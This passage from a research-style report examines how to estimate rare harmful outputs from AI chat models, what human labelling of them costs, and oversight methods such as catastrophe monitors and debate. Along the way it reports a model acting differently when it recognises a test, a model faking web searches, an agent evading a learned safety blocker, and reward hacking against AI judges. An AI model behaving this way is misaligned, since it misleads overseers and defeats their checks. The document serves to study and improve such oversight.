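If the real model would give a certain response once in a million attempts and the unsafe version would give it once in 100, each time the unsafe version gives it counts as 0.0001 of a case. This method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. By the rule of three, 500 clean responses from the real model would rule out only rates above one in 167.

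The estimate may miss some kinds of harm if the unsafe version doesn't produce all the kinds that the real model does. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings. An AI judge decided which responses were harmful. Small changes in a request's wording can also change the estimate greatly. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful response was about one in a million, but for a reworded version it was 19%.

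Liu and colleagues' method doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. It pauses the real model partway through writing many responses to one prompt, copies the partial responses that look likely to become harmful, and drops some of the others. Each copy carries only part of the original's weight, so copying the wrong partial responses makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

Such methods are less reliable for extremely rare events. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested several on small models, using events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some methods often found no examples and gave an estimate of zero, while another tended to overestimate. An estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the method has found similarly rare harms before.

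### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

All these methods estimate harm on the prompts the developer has, but a released model will receive far more. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate to larger numbers of prompts. They estimate each test prompt's probability of producing a harmful response, then look at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows. In their model, each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the negative logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor.

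Suppose the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast shrinks it by a third again at each step:

| Number of prompts | Highest probability of harm from one prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

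A developer could see from this that a model with no harmful responses in testing would probably produce some after release. But Jones and colleagues fit the line to only the ten highest-risk prompts, so a few unusual ones can change the forecast considerably.

Across tests of requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% when forecasts for 90,000 prompts were based on 900 test prompts. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Most of the tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, far less than the step from a test set to billions of messages.

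A developer can use these forecasts as a warning of a problem, but still needs the three million labels to prove that the rate of severe harm is below a limit. A forecast that is off by a factor of ten could put the rate at one in a million when it is actually one in 100,000.

### When the limit doesn't hold

The rule of three assumes that the test responses are independent, that they represent future use, and that the labels are correct.

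Responses aren't independent if harmful ones cluster in the same conversations. Suppose three million responses come from 300,000 conversations with ten responses each, and every response in a harmful conversation is harmful. The test then contains only 300,000 independent cases, and the limit is one in 100,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes a similar problem with self-driving cars, where a sudden change in driving conditions can cause a series of mistakes. It shows that assuming independence can make reliability claims too optimistic, though it doesn't always.

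Users also adapt. Suppose that after release someone finds a jailbreak that works one time in ten, and one prompt in 10,000 soon uses it. This jailbreak alone would cause harm on one prompt in 100,000, ten times the limit, even if the original test was perfect.

Ordinary use changes as well. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. They also tried to predict GPT-5.4's behaviour by having it answer prompts from earlier conversations. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. The main cause seems to have been a difference between the simulated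 and real environments, which more samples would not have fixed.

If labellers recognize only half of the severe harm they read, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. If they never recognize a certain kind of harm, such as subtly wrong instructions for handling a toxic chemical, no number of labels can put an upper limit on how often it occurs. False alarms are easier to correct, because a second person can check the few responses that the first labels harmful.

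Labels should also record the kind of failure, separating a chat model's needless refusals from its harmful answers. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a similar problem in records that count a safety monitor's errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers. It finds that such records can support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

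Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of conversations from real use. For simulations built from real conversations, the rate was much closer to the rate for real use. Testing on such simulations should therefore reduce the problem, but this is harder for agents because the developer also has to simulate their tools and files.

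### The limits of testing alone

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with aircraft software, which was commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that someone who has seen a program run for a certain time without failure, and has no other evidence, should give only even odds that it will run that long again without failing. Even odds of another billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of testing without a failure.

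Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, testing would take more than a million years on average to produce one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining faults are the ones that rarely cause failures.

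Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a month, tested at ten inputs a second, would need only 16 days of testing. Chat models are closer to this case than flight controllers are, because a developer can generate millions of responses in parallel, but someone still has to judge them. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible, but that doubts had shifted to the test equipment and to the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each result is correct. For harmlessness, the oracle is a human or AI judge. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the other evidence.

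One reply to the argument is to use that other evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) starts from a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and combines the test results with the least favourable assumptions that fit this belief. Strong prior confidence can reduce the testing required for self-driving cars to a feasible amount, but such confidence is hard to justify for chat models. Angell and colleagues tested five models that had all been trained to be safe. Even the safest gave at least one harmful response in 10,000 attempts for 18% of the requests.

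Earlier tests can also count as evidence when the setting changes, but they help less and less. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a self-driving car moves to a setting with fewer dangerous situations and passes 200 tests there. Adding 1,000 tests without a failure from the old setting raises confidence only from 84% to 90%.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests relying on staged release. Before an aircraft type enters service, regulators need confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, they become evidence for the next stage, with a larger fleet.

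A developer could also release a chat model in stages. After three million clean tests, and with no other evidence, the chance that the next 300,000 responses contain no severe harm is about 91%. For the next three million, it is 50%. But staged release works only if the developer finds out about failures. A plane crash is hard to miss, but a user who asked how to make a poison and got instructions is unlikely to report it. The developer would therefore need to label a sample of responses from each stage.

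## Pricing the work and seeing how it scales

Whether a developer can afford three million labels depends on how long each one takes and what the labellers earn. The basic formula is

cost = items × judgments per item × minutes per judgment × hourly pay / 60

Training annotators, checking their work and paying a vendor or platform all add to the cost. The developer has to repeat much of the work when the model or the harm policy changes.

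### What one judgment costs

Short absolute labels are the cheapest. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid people £9 ($12) an hour to label TikTok comments for hate speech. The 5,000 labels cost $416, or 8.3 cents each, including the recruitment platform's fee, which added a third to the wages. At that hourly rate, the wages work out to about 19 seconds per label.

Comparisons usually take longer because the annotator has to read two responses. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, each one took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost $0.10–0.70. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30–1.55 for labour alone. This figure is the $60,000 or more that a 2022 red-teaming project paid its crowdworkers, divided by the number of samples it collected.

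Long answers cost even more to compare. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators took 419 seconds on average to compare two long answers to a difficult question. When annotators also marked the passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons, the average rose only to 455 seconds, because they had already done the reading. Human judges rated models trained on this extra feedback higher than models trained on the plain comparisons. A developer paying for a harmlessness comparison could probably add an absolute label for each response at a similarly small extra cost.

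Annotator pay varies by country and skill. *TRACER* (2026) reports 50 RMB (about $7) an hour for annotators with around a year's experience. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, puts a smaller vendor contract at about $500,000 for six weeks of data deliveries.

### A harmlessness budget from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to train and test a chat model for harmlessness. The middle case has four parts:

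- 44,000 training comparisons, as many as Anthropic collected about harm in 2022.
- 28 judgments on each of 1,000 contested pairs, the number that the agreement rate in *BeaverTails* implies.
- 4,000 human comparisons to check an AI judge to within about 5 points in each of 19 harm categories.
- A final test of 300,000 responses. By the rule of three, finding no severe harm would put the rate below one in 100,000.

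If a comparison takes four minutes and an absolute label takes one, then at $20 an hour a comparison costs $1.33 and a label costs $0.33. The comparison cost is close to the estimate from Banerjee and colleagues.

| Work | Judgments | Hours | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training comparisons | 44,000 | 2,933 | $58,700 |
| Contested pairs | 28,000 | 1,867 | $37,300 |
| Checks of AI labels | 4,000 | 267 | $5,300 |
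| Final test | 300,000 | 5,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | 376,000 | 10,067 | $201,300 |

Adding 50% for training, quality checks and fees brings the total to $302,000. A second round for the next model doubles it to $604,000.

A new model needs fresh comparisons and a new final test. If only the harm policy changes, the developer can keep the old responses but has to pay people to judge them again.

The next table gives low and high values for each assumption. The last column shows how much the $604,000 total changes when only that assumption varies.

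| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Total if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in the final test | 3,000 | 300,000 | 3 million | $307,000 to $3.3 million |
| Minutes per comparison / per label | 1 / ⅓ | 4 / 1 | 7 / 2 | $176,000 to $1.1 million |
| Hourly pay | $12 | $20 | $40 | $362,000 to $1.2 million |
| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 4 | $302,000 to $1.2 million |
| Training comparisons | 10,000 | 44,000 | 166,800 | $468,000 to $1.1 million |
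| Judgments on contested pairs | 5,600 | 28,000 | 140,000 | $514,000 to $1.1 million |
| Training, checks and fees | 25% | 50% | 100% | $503,000 to $805,000 |
| Checks of AI labels | 2,000 | 4,000 | 38,000 | $596,000 to $740,000 |
| **All of them together** | **$4,650** | **$604,000** | **$44.9 million** | |

The total cost depends most on the final test. Showing that severe harm occurs in fewer than one response in a million, rather than one in 1,000, raises the total from about $0.3 million to $3.3 million. Cutting the training comparisons tenfold through better selection would lower the middle total by only about a quarter.

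AI labels are far cheaper than human ones. Banerjee and colleagues used AI to generate and label helpfulness comparisons for about one cent each. A few hundred dollars' worth produced most of the improvement possible with this kind of data. Human comparisons did better for two of three models, but only at a budget of $13,000. The study did not test harmlessness. Using cheaper labels for training also doesn't reduce the cost of the final test.

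Time can also be a constraint. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 annotators, who together produced 2,000–3,000 comparisons a week. At that rate, the 76,000 comparisons in one round of the middle case would take 25 to 38 weeks, and by then the developer might have replaced the model that wrote the responses.

### The cost to labellers

In the middle case, one round of comparisons takes about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Much of that time is spent on harmful requests and the answers to them. Wages don't capture what it is like to read descriptions of sexual abuse, graphic violence or encouragement to suicide for weeks at a time.

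Methods that save money can make the remaining work more distressing. When a filter selects the most suspicious responses, annotators see a much higher proportion of disturbing material than they would in a random sample. A developer should therefore limit each person's hours of exposure as well as set a budget in dollars. Annotators should also be able to refuse certain topics or stop without losing pay, which means hiring more people than the formula gives.

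### Watching an agent for rare catastrophes

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues measured the human time needed to keep an AI agent safe while it learned. A person watched the agent play Atari games and blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*. After about four hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking.

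The time needed is the number of seconds per action, times the number of actions watched for each attempted catastrophe, times the number of catastrophes the network needs to see. For *Pong*, this was

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours

The middle number was low because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes often. Once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted one only about every 100,000 actions. If the researchers had started with such an agent, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. At $20 an hour, the cost would have risen from about $90 to $53,000.

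In a harder game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching them all would take a person at least a year. They suggested having the agent look for catastrophes early on and calling the person only when the agent is near danger or in an unfamiliar situation.

The network blocked every catastrophe in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, but not in *Road Runner*, where dying on the first level counted as a catastrophe. After 16 million frames, the agent found a place at the top of the screen where it could die for extra points without the network detecting the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the network, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20, to one in 10,000 frames.

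### When one comparison takes an hour

*Pong* catastrophes are easy to recognize in under a second. Judging an agent's work on a long task can take much longer:

- *Counsel* (2026) reports 20 to 30 minutes for a person to review the errors that AI judges had flagged in one agent's run.
- In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), experts took an average of 68 minutes to compare two sets of plans and code for testing an agent, after two hours of training.
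- Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupations, which took over an hour per comparison.

Assuming experts earn $100 an hour, a 68-minute comparison costs $113. The 44,000 training comparisons would cost about $5 million in wages, 85 times as much as in the middle case. The number of comparisons may also grow, because the upper bounds for preference-based reinforcement learning rise steeply with the number of steps in a task.

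Repeated judging takes an especially large amount of expert time. The experts in *GDPval* agreed with one another 71% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, the single-pair formula would require 15 judgments per pair for 95% confidence, or more than 15 hours of expert time. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, so settling which of two results is better could take twice as long as doing the task.

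Sometimes people can't reach a reliable judgment. In *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), annotators recorded themselves doing computer tasks that typically took 121 steps. Other people then checked whether each of the 850 recordings satisfied its instructions. They could not resolve their doubts about 327 (38%), and the researchers did not use these as examples of success. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students looked for the step where an agent's failed run first went wrong. Two students chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart.

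This is also difficult for AI judges. On the harder part of the *AgentHorizon* benchmark, the best judge tested, GPT-5.5 with tools for inspecting the recording, rejected 90.0% of the failures but accepted only 71.8% of the successes. A developer relying on it would miss one failure in ten and still need people to recheck many good results.

### Comparing with an AI assistant

An AI assistant can point people to the relevant evidence, which may let them judge longer work in less time, but they may also accept its mistakes. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of legal review, people caught most of the assistant's errors, and the gains from its correct advice outweighed the losses from its wrong advice.

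Other results are less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on questions where the AI was unsure. The AI's suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong. People adopted wrong suggestions 61% of the time, and these are the cases where a developer most needs independent human judgment.

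An AI assistant's effect on raters' accuracy also depends on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), when the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict with its reasoning or confidence were significantly less accurate than unassisted raters. The drop was smaller, and not statistically significant, when the AI showed only a verdict or no verdict. A cautious design would therefore show annotators the relevant steps of an agent's run and leave the verdict to them.

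### Debate and the number of human judgments

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a different kind of assistance, called debate. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which answer is right. A person judging a long contract, for example, would not have to read all of it, because the model arguing against the contract would point to the clause in dispute.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) calculates how many human judgments such a debate needs. One debater writes out every step of its argument. The other picks a single step to dispute, and people judge only that step. If people always answer the same question in the same way, the number of judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. "Doubly efficient" means that the judge does very little work and the honest debater needs only a realistic amount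 of computing.

Because people's answers vary, another version has the first debater predict what share of people would agree with the disputed step. People then vote on it, and the first debater loses if the prediction is too far off. The number of votes needed grows as K², where K measures how sensitive the final conclusion is to small changes in people's answers. If the chance of a "yes" to each question changes by up to 0.001, the chance of reaching the conclusion changes by at most 0.001 × K.

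The number of votes is constant but can still be very large. With the constants printed in the paper and K = 1, people would have to vote about 20 million times on the disputed step. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, so 20 million is not a requirement, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a developer could afford the votes needed. It also guarantees only a 60% chance that the honest side wins, so the developer would have to repeat the debate to be more certain.

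For harmlessness, K could be large. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and is judged harmless if nobody objects to any of them. If the chance of an objection at each step rises from zero to 0.001, the chance of at least one objection rises from zero to 63%. K is then at least 630, which multiplies the number of votes needed by about 400,000. Asking several people about each step and taking the majority view would make the conclusion less sensitive to stray objections.

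The theorem also makes the demanding assumptions that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately and that there is a written argument people could check in full given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions. The count also applies to only one debate, while training a model takes many.

### Shorter arguments and fewer debaters

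Writing out every step of an argument may be impractical for a large program. If the debaters give only an outline and expand it when challenged, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that its opponent can't find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having the opponent estimate the probability that each part is true. The first debater must then show that one of these estimates is wrong. The method can reject a correct argument whose conclusion depends on very small changes in the probabilities. A later version of the paper corrects an error in how the main theorem defined this condition.

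*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a debate is about a calculation with a million simple logical operations, it is enough for the judge to read 23 bits, or yes-or-no symbols, of the transcript. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and reading a bit is not the same as making a human judgment, so the result doesn't mean that 23 human judgments would settle a question about harm.

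Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. They use a single AI model and have people check a sample of the answers it relied on. If the conclusion would still hold if 1% of those answers were wrong, the number of checks needed is roughly proportional to 1/0.01, or 100, however long the task is. But a conclusion that an agent did no harm can depend on one answer, such as whether it had permission to delete a file, and a small sample would probably miss that answer.

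### What happens when people judge debates

The theorems don't show whether real people reach the right answer after a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The questions covered unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, and about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

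Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser instead argued for one answer, which was sometimes wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that was not statistically significant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) similarly found that debate improved accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser did not improve it overall.

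An accuracy of 57.6% is still close to guessing. If every question were equally hard and people's errors were independent, the single-pair formula would require about 260 judges per question for 95% confidence. Carro and colleagues found that even small groups were more accurate than individuals. When they weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate in a group before the final decision did not improve accuracy further.

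According to their review, debate helped in earlier experiments when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but without that advantage it did not consistently beat letting judges answer directly. None of these experiments measured how many comparisons debate would save in training a model to be harmless.

Developers could use weaker AI models as judges to save human time, but the evidence on this is also mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but several other AI judges did not improve, and one small model became much less accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reported better results in mathematics. A model trained with an ordinary AI judge soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, whereas debate kept the judge reliable throughout training. The researchers could measure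 the judge's reliability because the mathematics problems had known answers. For harmlessness, they would have needed people to check the judge's decisions.
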